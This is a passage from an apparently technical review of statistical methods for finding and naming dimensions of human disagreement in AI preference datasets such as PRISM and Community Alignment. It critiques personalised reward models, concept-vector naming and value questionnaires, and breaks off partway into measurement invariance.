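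Shuffling doesn't catch this, because it removes the correlations that create the false dimension. A better check is to fit a one-dimensional model that includes each item's split, generate artificial labels from it, and factor those labels in the same way. If a similar second dimension appears, the one-dimensional model is enough to explain the one in the real data. In the study by Cucco and colleagues, annotators take the place of items, so the two camps could simply be strict and lenient people. The published thresholds suggest they are not, because both camps contain strict and lenient annotators and their average thresholds are almost identical, 0.82 and 0.79.

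Another false dimension can appear when people approve only of responses close to their own position. Suppose five annotators prefer strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each approves of answers within one level of their own. An SVD of their approvals gives three main patterns. The largest has the same sign for everyone and reflects how widely approved the middle answers are. The other two are:

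| Preferred strictness | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.58 |

The second pattern runs from lenient to strict. The third groups both extremes against the middle, so a researcher might call it "moderation". But it adds no information, since anyone who knows an annotator's preferred strictness can work it out. It arises because the annotator at 1 shares no approved answers with the annotators at 4 or 5, so the data contain no evidence that 5 is further away than 4. On a graph of the two patterns, the annotators form a curve that statisticians call a horseshoe. If a plot of two fitted dimensions has this shape, researchers can fit an ideal-point model such as PAL with a single dimension. If the one-dimensional model predicts hidden choices as well as the two-dimensional one, the extra dimension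 is probably an artefact.

False dimensions can also appear if annotators choose what to judge. Suppose every annotator has a 90% chance of choosing the first response on any item, so there is no persistent disagreement. Half the annotators judge only items about religion, and the other half judge only items about work. If researchers code the first response as 1, the second as −1 and a missing judgment as 0, an SVD will produce two dimensions, one for each group. These dimensions reflect which items each group judged, and they would pass a shuffling test.

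Subtracting each item's average over its filled cells, before filling the blanks, removes the false dimensions in this example. This subtraction isn't enough if people choose items on which they have unusual opinions, and Barash and Gavish's formula doesn't cover that case either. A stronger check is to assign some items at random and see whether weights estimated from self-chosen items also predict choices on the assigned ones. Community Alignment nearly allows this check because it mixes fixed and self-written prompts. In PRISM, which has no fixed prompts, a dimension that seems to separate devout from secular people may partly separate people who asked about religion from people who didn't.

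### The argument that values must be low-dimensional

Some alignment researchers have a more theoretical reason to expect a small K. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels. The argument uses a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 for learning a person's goals by watching what they do:

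demonstrations = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features that matter to the person, ε is the tolerated error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the person plans. The essay sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. If the person plans about 100 steps ahead, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The essay concludes that learning would be hopeless if values had 1,000 dimensions, but might be possible with 10.

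The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, not the minimum needed. Even for ten dimensions, the easier case, that number is 120 million, far more than anyone could collect from one person. If it were a minimum, learning ten dimensions would be nearly as hopeless as the harder case. The essay expresses confidence only in the direction of the argument, not in the numbers.

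It also cites the PCA study by Luo and colleagues as evidence that a few dimensions capture most preferences, although those components describe variation among responses, not among people.

The essay proposes a test in which researchers collect N comparisons on questions about values and measure how prediction improves as N grows. If values have k dimensions, the improvement should slow sharply somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons. For k of about 10, the essay puts this at around 150. The result would be hard to interpret, because a slowdown at 150 also fits k = 12 if the rule is k², or k = 40 if it is k log k. Its position also depends on how noisy the answers are and how varied the questions are. If every question is about frankness, prediction will level off early whatever else people value. Researchers could improve the test by repeating questions, to measure how much of the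 remaining error comes from people contradicting themselves, and by running it on simulated people with a known number of dimensions.

Finding few dimensions would also be weak evidence that few exist. Suppose people differ in 20 independent ways, each with a variance equal to 5% of the noise variance, so that together they vary as much as the noise. With 200 annotators, 500 items and 5% of the cells filled, the detection limit is 6.3% of the noise variance, so an SVD would find none of the 20.

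A small K also wouldn't show that values are simple. A commenter on the essay points out that a language model may represent elephants with a single direction, but one number along that direction wouldn't explain elephants to an alien that had never heard of them. The number is useful only to a system that already knows a great deal. Similarly, one dimension in a reward model may depend on everything its embeddings encode about piety or fairness. The essay's k and a factor model's K also count different things. If everyone cared about the same 1,000 features to the same degree, their values would be complicated, but there would be no persistent disagreement to factor.

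## Testing whether individual weights predict new judgements

If a model has learned something lasting about an annotator, it should predict that person's future choices better than a model that uses the same weights for everyone. To test this, researchers hide some of each person's choices and fit the model to the rest. They then predict the hidden choices three times, using the person's own weights, the shared weights and another annotator's weights.

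### Own weights, shared weights and another person's

In the earlier example, annotator A's weights on frankness and gentleness are (3, 1), B's are (1, 3) and the average is (2, 2). Each set of weights would predict A's choices correctly this often:

| Weights used | Trade-off items only | One trade-off item in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A's own | 88% | 97% |
| Shared | 50% | 93% |
| B's | 12% | 90% |

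When trade-off items are rare, even B's weights predict 90% of A's choices, so the gaps between the rows are more informative than overall accuracy.

The two gaps measure different things, because estimated weights contain noise. Suppose people's true weights on one dimension vary around the shared weight with variance s², and each estimate adds noise with variance n. The average squared error in a person's weight is then:

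- n, using their own estimated weight
- s², using the shared weight
- n + 2s², using another person's estimated weight

If s² is 1 and n is 2, the error is 2 for a person's own weight, 1 for the shared weight and 4 for another person's weight. The shared weight does best, although people really differ, because there are too few labels to estimate anyone's weight well. A person's own weight still beats another person's, which is equally noisy. Comparing own weights with shared ones therefore shows whether personalising helps with the labels available, and comparing them with another person's shows whether they contain any information about the individual.

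A penalty on deviations pulls each person's estimate towards the shared weight. In this example, the best mixture is one-third the person's own estimate and two-thirds the shared weight, which lowers the error to 0.67. If the penalty is too strong, everyone's weights become the same and both gaps fall to zero, however much people differ.

Researchers should also hold out whole prompts or conversations, not single pairs of responses. A choice among four responses yields three pairs with the same winner. If two of these pairs go into training and the third into the test, the model may predict the third just by recognising the winning text. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole conversation turns, 20% for tuning the model and 20% for the final test. Two turns of one conversation could still be split between training and test, which would tend to make individual weights look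 more predictive than they are. Two people's choices on the same Community Alignment prompt could also be split this way, which would mostly inflate the results for shared weights.

If the gaps are zero, either people don't differ in ways that affect their choices or the method can't detect how they differ. A planted control helps separate these explanations. Researchers insert known differences between annotators into the data and check whether the method finds them.

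### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues designed their model, Reward Basis Decomposition, to separate what annotators share from how they differ:

annotator's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

After fitting the model, they set every deviation to zero and predicted the hidden choices again. Both versions have the same features and come from the same training run, so this comparison is cleaner than one between two separately trained models, which could differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to personalisation.

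The test used 200 Community Alignment annotators who had worked in English and supplied at least 50 usable pairs. The median annotator had 225 pairs, which probably came from about 75 choices among four responses. The embeddings came from Skywork, an existing reward model that predicted 64.0% of the hidden choices before any further fitting. Reward Basis Decomposition added 3.0 percentage points. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. The paper is inconsistent about which version was more accurate, but the difference is so small that it hardly matters. Essentially all the improvement came from learning what these annotators had in common.

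The 0.19 measures how much results varied between runs, not how much they would vary with a different set of test choices. If the two versions disagreed on 5% of the 9,010 hidden pairs, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point, and larger if predictions for pairs from the same choice tend to be right or wrong together. The test could therefore have missed a small gain from individual weights.

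The researchers also checked whether their penalty had suppressed real differences. They varied its strength from 0 (no penalty) to 16 and found no reliable gain at any setting. They found none among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250 either, which makes a shortage of labels a less likely explanation for the result on Community Alignment.

Accuracy is a fairly coarse measure here. With one dimension, a personal deviation affects accuracy only if it reverses the sign of someone's weight, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases. With more dimensions, a deviation can change predictions without reversing a sign, but accuracy still misses improvements that log loss would capture.

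The test on PRISM used less data and covered 1,029 people, with a median of 15 hidden pairs each. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their hidden judgements about as well as another person's weights did.

### Annotators the model had not seen

Individual weights might be more useful for new annotators, since the basis is already fixed and the model has only a few numbers to learn for each. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 annotators, then estimated deviations for another 60 from a limited number of pairs. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of the new annotators' hidden choices.

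| Pairs from each newcomer | Accuracy with personal deviation | Change from shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

With five or ten pairs, the deviations probably fitted noise. The difference was slightly larger with 50 pairs than with 25, although the paper describes it as disappearing with more labels. The shared weights beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on these new annotators, about as much as on annotators from the training data.

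Preferences shared by annotators may still be specific to one dataset. The shared direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of Community Alignment choices, fewer than the original reward model did. A model can therefore improve on one dataset without learning what people want in general.

The researchers also refitted the model on five different divisions of the data into training and test sets. The average cosine between fits was 0.86 for both the shared direction and individuals' directions. Each person's direction was almost the same as the shared one, so the two were bound to be about equally stable, and the figure for individuals doesn't show that personal tastes are stable. A better test would compare only each person's deviation from the shared direction across divisions.

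### Could the method have found individual tastes?

For their first planted control, Eldagla and colleagues gave each of their 60 artificial annotators a few strong likes and dislikes among ten concepts. These tastes determined 14,400 choices between pairs of responses from the shared pool, which a language model had written. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs.

| Weights used | Hidden choices predicted, one division of the data |
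|---|---|
| The annotator's own | 91% |
| Another annotator's | 58% |
| One set for everyone | 52% |

Averaged over four runs, annotators' own weights predicted their new judgements 40 percentage points better than another annotator's weights did. The method can evidently detect individual tastes when they are strong and consistent.

These artificial annotators were much easier to model than people. Their choices were always consistent, and the researchers removed pairs on which an annotator was nearly indifferent. Their tastes were directions in the same embeddings that the model used, so it could represent them exactly. A single dimension with positive and negative weights predicted 89% of choices, which suggests that much of the planted disagreement lay along one line. LoRe, which does not allow negative weights, needed two dimensions to do as well and was at chance with one. The control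 is therefore weak evidence that the method could find several subtler differences.

The fitted directions also often failed to identify individuals, even though they predicted judgements well. Only about half were closer to their own annotator's true direction than to anyone else's. People with similar tastes make similar choices, so a weight vector can be useful for predicting someone's judgements without reliably describing that particular person.

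The second control used PRISM's real responses. The researchers picked a direction in the embeddings and removed whatever the real choices revealed about it. They then planted a signal by dividing people into two groups and shifting the difference between chosen and rejected responses along that direction, one way for one group and the opposite way for the other. With 15 pairs per person, individual weights predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single set of weights. Without the planted signal, individual weights predicted only 54%.

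However, the planted signal was very large. Even the weaker of the two reported strengths was half the typical length of a difference between two embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a difference of length L typically extends only L/64 along a random direction, so the weaker signal was about 32 times as large as the difference naturally found along such a direction. Finding it shows that 15 pairs are enough to detect a very large divide, but doesn't show that they are enough to detect an ordinary one. A more informative control would weaken the signal until the method could no longer find it, and add contradictory answers at a realistic rate. Researchers could then use the result on real annotators to put an upper limit on how much their tastes differ.

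### LoRe's published and corrected results

Bose and colleagues reported a much larger gain from individual weights. On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of hidden choices, compared with 62.5% for one shared model fitted to the same embeddings. LoRe did equally well for the 643 people in its training data and for 643 new people, who had each supplied 3.87 comparisons on average.

Eldagla and colleagues report two errors in the code released with LoRe. The more serious one is the formatting bug described earlier, which added extra punctuation to rejected responses. According to them, fixing it reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the original reward model. The other error affected a penalty meant to keep the basis close to the original reward model. The code loaded numbers from an internal layer instead of the part that produces the reward.

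They add that LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the formatting bug had affected the published accuracies. But the bug doesn't fully explain those figures. One direction is enough to detect the punctuation, so a shared model trained on the faulty data should also have scored about 98%. In the LoRe paper, the shared model scored 62.5% and LoRe scored 71.0%. The published experiment may therefore have differed from the released code in other ways.

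Cai and colleagues reran LoRe and found no advantage on PRISM, where LoRe scored 63.0% and a shared model scored 64.4%. Both papers also tested LoRe on 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 training labels per person, Bose and colleagues reported 65.6% for LoRe and 60.0% for a shared model, while Cai and colleagues reported 68.3% and 67.8%. The shared model scored about eight points higher in Cai and colleagues' paper and LoRe about three, so much of the original gap may have come from a weak shared model. The data processing probably differed too, because the unadapted reward model also scored about six points higher.

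LoRe works when its assumptions hold. Bose and colleagues simulated people whose tastes were different blends of ten existing reward models. For the most varied group, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices, compared with 86.4% for a shared model. Like the planted controls, this simulation tests the method but doesn't measure how much real people differ.

### Gains reported for other methods

PReF, the PRISM-X experiment and Meta Reward Modeling (Cai and colleagues' method) all showed some benefit from personal information. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found some benefit, using a reward model that writes a description of each user before scoring responses. The model was tested on PRISM and on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

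| Method | Result with personal information | Compared with | Same data for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% of PRISM choices | 64.4% for a shared model | Yes |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% of PRISM choices | 63.3% for a shared model | Same dataset, but a different kind of model |
| PReF | Preferred 67% of the time | GPT-4o's default answers | No |
| PRISM-X | First choice in 31.8% of trials | 28.5% for a shared model | Yes |

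In a like-for-like comparison, Meta Reward Modeling beats the shared model by half a percentage point. Newer embeddings raised its score to 65.3%, but the shared model appears to have used the older ones, so the larger gap probably reflects both the method and the embeddings. Even the half point may not come from individual weights, because the method moves each person's weights only one small step from the shared initial weights and trains the shared features differently from the ordinary model. Cai and colleagues removed several parts of the method in turn, but none of these variants used the initial weights without adapting them, which would show how much the adaptation adds.

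They also report that the method predicts only 38% of choices for the worst-served tenth of PRISM participants, which is below chance. Bad luck could account for much of this result, so it isn't strong evidence that these people have unusual values. If everyone's true accuracy were 65% and each person had 15 test choices, the worst tenth would still average about 43%. To find out whether the same people are consistently harder to predict, researchers could identify them on one set of choices and test them on another.

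P-GenRM's advantage over the shared model is also hard to attribute to its use of personal history. P-GenRM reasons in words about a person's earlier choices, while the shared model assigns a score directly, so P-GenRM might do better even without knowing whose choices it is predicting. In a more useful comparison by Zhang and colleagues, P-GenRM predicted 65.8% of PRISM choices when it averaged eight scores based on the person's own history, and 57.7% when the eight scores were based on the histories of similar people. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 73.6% and 66.9%.

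This is the best evidence among these methods that a person's past choices contain information about that person, but it does not yet show lasting tastes. The history may include earlier turns of the conversation being judged, which would help the model understand the question as well as the person. The benchmark also uses data selected because personalisation seemed likely to help. A fairer test would use only histories from other conversations and include the people who were left out.

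A smaller experiment in the same paper used people's statements instead of their past choices. OpenAI's o3 model correctly predicted 62.4% of a sample of PRISM choices without information about the person, and 64.2% when also given that person's description of how an AI should behave. The difference is only 1.8 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for it, but it suggests that some preferences may be easier to learn from what people say than from a handful of their choices.

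PReF's 67% win rate (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%) comes from real people, but it doesn't show that their preferences differed. Shenfeld and colleagues estimated 28 volunteers' weights from 15 choices each, then had each volunteer compare 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's default ones. If nearly everyone had wanted shorter answers, for example, PReF could have learned that from each volunteer separately and won just as often. To rule this out, the researchers could have shown volunteers answers written for somebody else or for the group's average weights.

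The researchers did compare PReF with a shared model elsewhere and found clear gains, but language models supplied the labels. In one of the two datasets, the researchers built in the differences between simulated people by randomly assigning each one two traits, such as liking long answers. The study with volunteers used features learned from these simulated people. It therefore tested whether a set of mostly stylistic preferences was useful to real people, not whether disagreement between real people produces useful dimensions.

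### PRISM-X: the same people, two years later

Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test with real people. They trained two versions of the same Llama model on PRISM's ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned a weight vector for each participant. These weights mixed shared components much as LoRe's do, but the mixture guided what the model wrote instead of scoring finished responses. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to both versions, the original Llama model, and a model whose instructions described the participant, without knowing which was which.

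Participants wrote an opening message and picked the best of four replies. They chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the shared version 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the model with written instructions 17.7%. When they chose either the personalised or the shared version, they picked the personalised one about 53% of the time. The difference between the personalised and shared versions had a p-value of 0.054 after correction for the number of comparisons, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

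After longer conversations, the personalised and shared versions did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. However, participants rated the personalised version 1.46 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, a small but statistically significant difference. The personalised version scored 5.78 points higher than the original model and the shared version 4.33 points higher, so about three-quarters of the improvement came without individual weights.

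Longer replies explain part of both improvements, since participants tended to prefer them and both trained versions wrote more than the original model. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised version kept more of its lead than the shared version did, which is some evidence that the individual weights did more than lengthen the replies. However, the personalised version also had extra parameters and a different training objective, and no participant tried it with someone else's weights, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.46 points depended on matching the weights to the right person.

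Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, which is relevant to the simulated labels in PReF's comparisons. The simulated participants saw the real conversations and picked the real person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings matched their top ranking 69% of the time. The simulated participants reproduced the overall results well but put the shared version ahead of the personalised one, reversing the comparison that matters most here.

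### What the result leaves open

Reward Basis Decomposition found no gain from individual weights, but it tested only one set of embeddings. These came from Skywork, whose developers trained it to give each response a single score, so the embeddings may have lost some of what people disagree about. Annotators on some language tasks contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. If the same were true here, the best possible accuracy would be between 75% (if annotators answered half the items at random and the rest consistently) and 85% (if all items were equally uncertain). The model reached 67%. Individual tastes could account for some of the difference, but so could shared preferences that the embeddings don't capture.

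PRISM has too few labels per person to reveal modest differences. If a person's choices are close to 50/50 and the two responses differ by one unit on a single dimension, the standard error of that person's weight is about 0.5 after 15 choices. An error of that size moves a 50% prediction to 62%. After 75 choices, the standard error is about 0.23, which moves the prediction to 56%. The Community Alignment result is therefore more informative, although estimating eight dimensions at once would be harder than this example suggests.

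Restricting Community Alignment to English leaves out about two-thirds of its comparisons, including many that could show differences between countries. Those differences could be real even if individual weights are useless for prediction. Suppose two countries' average weights differ by 0.2, and people within each country vary by about the same amount. With 75 choices per person, noise would hide most of a difference that size in any one person's weights. Averaged over 440 people per country, about the size of Community Alignment's balanced samples, the difference between countries would have a standard error of 0.02 and would be easy to detect.

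None of these experiments tested averages of this kind. Researchers could test them by predicting each person's held-out choices using the average weights of other people from the same country, then using another country's average.

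## Deciding what a dimension means

A dimension is a list of numbers that somebody has to name, and several names may fit. Suppose a dimension separates annotators who prefer responses that tell a grieving person to pray from annotators who prefer responses that suggest therapy. If the responses about prayer are also warmer and use fewer bullet points, the dimension could represent religiosity, warmth or a dislike of lists.

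Researchers first have to settle on one version of a dimension, since other mixtures of the basis dimensions predict every choice equally well. To name it, they then read the responses at its two ends, compare it with directions whose meaning they think they know, or check which kinds of people have high weights on it.

### Reading the items at the extremes

The most direct method is to sort items by their feature difference and read the ones at both ends. These responses usually differ in several ways at once, and readers tend to pick the most noticeable. They may also describe the prompts instead of the responses. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a reward model made of 20 specialised parts. The researchers named each part from the examples that the model most often sent to it. One part handled requests for advice or feedback on a personal, professional or academic challenge,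 which identifies a topic but not what people wanted in an answer.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, automated the reading for seven datasets. For each pair of responses, a sparse autoencoder (a small neural network) rewrote the difference between their embeddings as a sum of about four features from a list of 32. A language model read five pairs with large values on a feature and described what distinguished the responses. Another model, given only this description, judged which response in each of 300 new pairs had more of the described quality. The researchers kept a description only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values.

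This check is useful but lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, even though a name with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature.

Even an accurate name can mislead. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win than others of the same length. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so annotators may have disliked off-topic answers. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

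Some annotators had written down why they chose a response, which allowed a further check. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair. It also found a match 33% of the time for inactive features, so a match is fairly easy to get by chance.

### What preference datasets reward

Many of the features with large effects concern format or tone:

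| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |

Movva and colleagues adjusted these figures for word count, so length alone probably doesn't explain them. The PRISM result on tone is harder to interpret because some participants may think a machine should stay out of political arguments, while others may just like formal prose.

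The table shows average preferences. To measure disagreement, the researchers gave each Community Alignment annotator a separate weight for a feature and estimated how much the weights varied. Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists, for which the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Personalising this feature, using up to 16 conversations per person, improved predictions by about one point of AUC. AUC measures ranking accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

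A factor model fitted to Community Alignment could therefore easily return layout as its leading dimension, even though the dataset's designers wanted responses that differed in values. But the ranking may understate moral disagreement, because the researchers rescaled every feature to have the same spread before fitting. This shrinks the weights on rare features, so a strong disagreement that comes up in few prompts can rank below a mild one about layout.

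### Comparing a dimension with concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in embedding space that is meant to represent a named quality. To make one for confidence, researchers have a language model write pairs of responses that differ only in how confident they sound. They subtract the embedding of the less confident response from that of the more confident one, then average the differences over the pairs. They can then compute the cosine similarity between this vector and a fitted dimension.

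Eldagla and colleagues made vectors for eleven concepts from 550 pairs and compared them with the direction shared by 941 Community Alignment annotators. They didn't name individual dimensions on real data, because personal weights had not improved prediction. Compared with 10,000 random directions, seven of the eleven cosines were larger than chance would explain, but their magnitudes were only about 0.04 to 0.08. The "values" concept was not among the seven. After the researchers removed what the shared direction had in common with the original reward model, five concepts, mostly related to quality and style, still stood out: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting.

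The eleven concepts also overlapped heavily. The vectors for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so any direction close to one would be close to the other. Effective rank measures how many separate directions a set of vectors covers. It would be 11 if the concepts were equally prominent and all at right angles, and 1 if they were identical. Here it was 3.48, so the seven results are far from independent.

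For six concepts, the researchers gave the same instructions to two language models and compared the resulting vectors:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Repetition | −0.25 | −0.04 |

The average agreement between the two models' vectors was 0.667. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because when the researchers split one model's pairs in half, the two halves gave vectors with cosines between 0.85 and 0.99. For repetition, the two models' vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, although both sets of texts looked correct. One model might repeat itself by padding an answer and the other by reusing a phrase in a short one, so the vectors would reflect length as well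 as repetition.

Eldagla and colleagues repeated the naming with the second model's concept vectors. The concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. This test is more informative than their warning that the alignments are much smaller than 0.667, because 0.667 measures how well two concept vectors agree, while an alignment measures how close a dimension is to one of them.

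A small cosine also doesn't show that a concept is unimportant. On PRISM, the shared direction had a cosine of only 0.012 with the original reward model's direction, well within the range for random directions. Yet the scores the two directions gave to responses had a correlation of 0.63. On Community Alignment, the cosine was 0.055 and the correlation 0.75. Removing the part of the shared direction that lay along the original one, about 0.3% of its squared length, lowered accuracy on Community Alignment from 70.5% to 66.3%. The paper's text describes accuracy as unchanged, but its table shows this drop. Researchers should therefore also compare the scores that the concept vector and the dimension give to real responses.

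Comparing lists of sparse autoencoder features has the same weakness. The researchers took the 50 strongest of 16,384 features for the shared direction and for the original one. The lists had one feature in common on PRISM and two on Community Alignment, despite the similar scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones at detecting known properties from five features, with gaps of 3% to 8%. Good performance on such tests is therefore weak evidence that individual features mean anything.

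Length doesn't explain the shared direction in any simple way. Always choosing the response with more words picked the preferred response in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs. But this test can't rule out length as the explanation for a dimension of disagreement, because annotators' opposite preferences about length would cancel out. Researchers have to check separately for each annotator whether length predicts their choices.

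### Questionnaires and demographics

Correlating weights with age or country rarely identifies a value, because people of different ages and countries differ in many other ways. A questionnaire about values is more direct. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) used one to study the ratings themselves, without fitting dimensions. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each to rate the offensiveness of 40 items, mostly social media comments, on a five-point scale. Participants then answered 36 questions about the six moral foundations mentioned earlier, which include care, proportionality and purity.

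Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, but the 39.5% includes every stable difference between individuals, such as how readily they call anything offensive. The measured effects of values were much smaller. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points.

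Ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, which is generous on a scale from 1 to 5, care would explain only about 3% of the differences between individuals.

The study also doesn't establish that a person's own values matter more than their country's. A one-point difference in a country's average care score was associated with a 0.27-point difference in ratings, almost twice the individual effect. The country effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), but an estimate from only 21 countries was bound to be imprecise.

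The link with care is probably real, but small. Format is unlikely to explain it, since every region rated comments from the same pool. A habit of choosing high numbers is a more plausible explanation, because it would raise both questionnaire scores and offensiveness ratings, but it should have affected all six moral concerns, and only care and purity helped to explain the differences between regions. Some of the regional disagreement was about what "offensive" means. Half the participants received a definition that mentioned profanity and rudeness, and regional differences were somewhat smaller among them.

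### Describing values in words

A language model can also describe a person's values in ordinary sentences. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one model read some of a person's ratings and write such a profile. They trained another model to predict the person's remaining ratings from the profile, and measured how much lower its log loss was than when it had no information about the person. On four large datasets, the profiles gave over 70% of the improvement that came from seeing the ratings they were based on. For example, if those ratings lowered the loss from 0.60 to 0.50, the profile would lower it to below 0.53.

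Five datasets recorded demographics, and profiles also predicted better than demographics on four of them. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party loyalty was highly predictive.

The 70% figure shows that profiles summarize how people rate, and do it well, but they may not describe people's values. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for toxicity, sorting people into two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information. One profile described people who tolerate offensive language, and the other described people who are sensitive to it. This could be a moral difference or just a difference in strictness. On PRISM, the groups included people who like simple answers and people who like comprehensive ones, which may be mostly a preference about length.

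To test whether profiles mean what they appear to mean, Sorensen and colleagues gave another language model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It matched them correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% of the time on the other datasets, though the task was easier because they had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most. The result shows that the predicting model follows the text of a profile, but not that the text describes the person. They acknowledge that several different values could explain the same ratings. Because profiles are editable, researchers could delete every sentence about style or strictness and measure how well the remaining text predicts ratings.

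In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) started from the reasons attached to judgements in ValuePrism, a dataset that pairs each verdict on an everyday situation with a supporting value, right or duty. They clustered the embeddings of these reasons with k-means and had GPT-4o summarise each cluster. A psychologist then chose the largest number of clusters whose summaries were still distinct. For duties, this gave three clusters, which emphasised care and solidarity, protection and law, and dignity and autonomy. With four clusters, two summaries repeated care and avoiding harm, and one was mainly about looking after family. The family cluster may reflect the topic of the situations as much as a value.

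Knowing the group improved prediction on duties, with an AUC of 78 compared with 69 for a model trained on majority labels. However, the researchers assigned each test judgement to a group by reading the reason given for that judgement. Someone who cites the right to life has already revealed a good deal about their verdict on putting down an injured animal. ValuePrism also has no annotator IDs, so we can't tell from it whether anyone applies the same value across situations. Format is less of a concern here, because different reasons often accompany opposite verdicts on the same situation.

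The researchers also had GPT-4o mini sort judgements into ten standard types of value, and psychologists approved 95% of a sample of 3,000. But the psychologists saw the proposed type before deciding whether it was correct, and people often accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves.

### A procedure for testing a name

A name is more convincing if it helps somebody predict choices that played no part in choosing it. Researchers could test one as follows:

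1. Split the items into a naming half and a test half, keeping all items with the same prompt together. Estimate the dimension and the annotators' weights from the naming half only.
2. Read items from both ends and the middle of the dimension in the naming half. Write a name with a one-sentence description, then write rival descriptions such as "prefers longer answers", "prefers paragraphs" and "prefers a warmer tone".
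3. In the test half, find items on which an annotator with a high weight and one with a low weight chose differently. Show them to people who know the description but not the weights or choices, and ask which response the high-weight annotator chose.
4. Give the rival descriptions to other people and repeat the test. Keep the name only if it predicts better than its rivals, including on items where the two responses have similar length, layout and tone.
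5. Compare the weights with a values questionnaire that the annotators completed separately. Write down beforehand which of its scores should correlate with the dimension and which should not.

Even a perfect name won't give perfect predictions. Suppose high-weight annotators choose the response about prayer 60% of the time and low-weight annotators 40%. When a high-weight and a low-weight annotator disagree, the high-weight annotator will have chosen prayer in 69% of cases, so no name for the dimension could predict better than 69%. With 400 such items, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the test could distinguish 69% from guessing but not from a rival name that scores 66%. The test also needs items that several people judged, so Community Alignment's shared prompts would suit it, but PRISM's prompts would not.

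In the grief example, a dimension of religiosity should correlate more strongly with concern for purity than with concern for proportionality, and still do so after adjusting for how much each annotator likes lists. The correlation with purity will probably look weak even if the name is right, because noise in the weights and the questionnaire reduces it. If 30% of the variance in estimated weights and 80% of the variance in questionnaire scores reflect real differences, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.24. That is easy to distinguish from zero with 1,000 annotators, but not with 60.

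## Testing whether the dimensions hold in other populations

A dimension that measures religiosity among American annotators may measure something else among Indian annotators. For example, advice to pray might appeal mainly to devout people in one country but seem like ordinary politeness to nearly everyone in the other. Before comparing the two countries' weights, researchers need evidence that the same items measure the same thing in both. This condition is called measurement invariance, and several well-known values questionnaires have failed tests of it.

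### Three levels of invariance

The usual tests start from a one-factor model, in which each answer depends on one underlying position. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as:

answer = α + λ × ξ + ε

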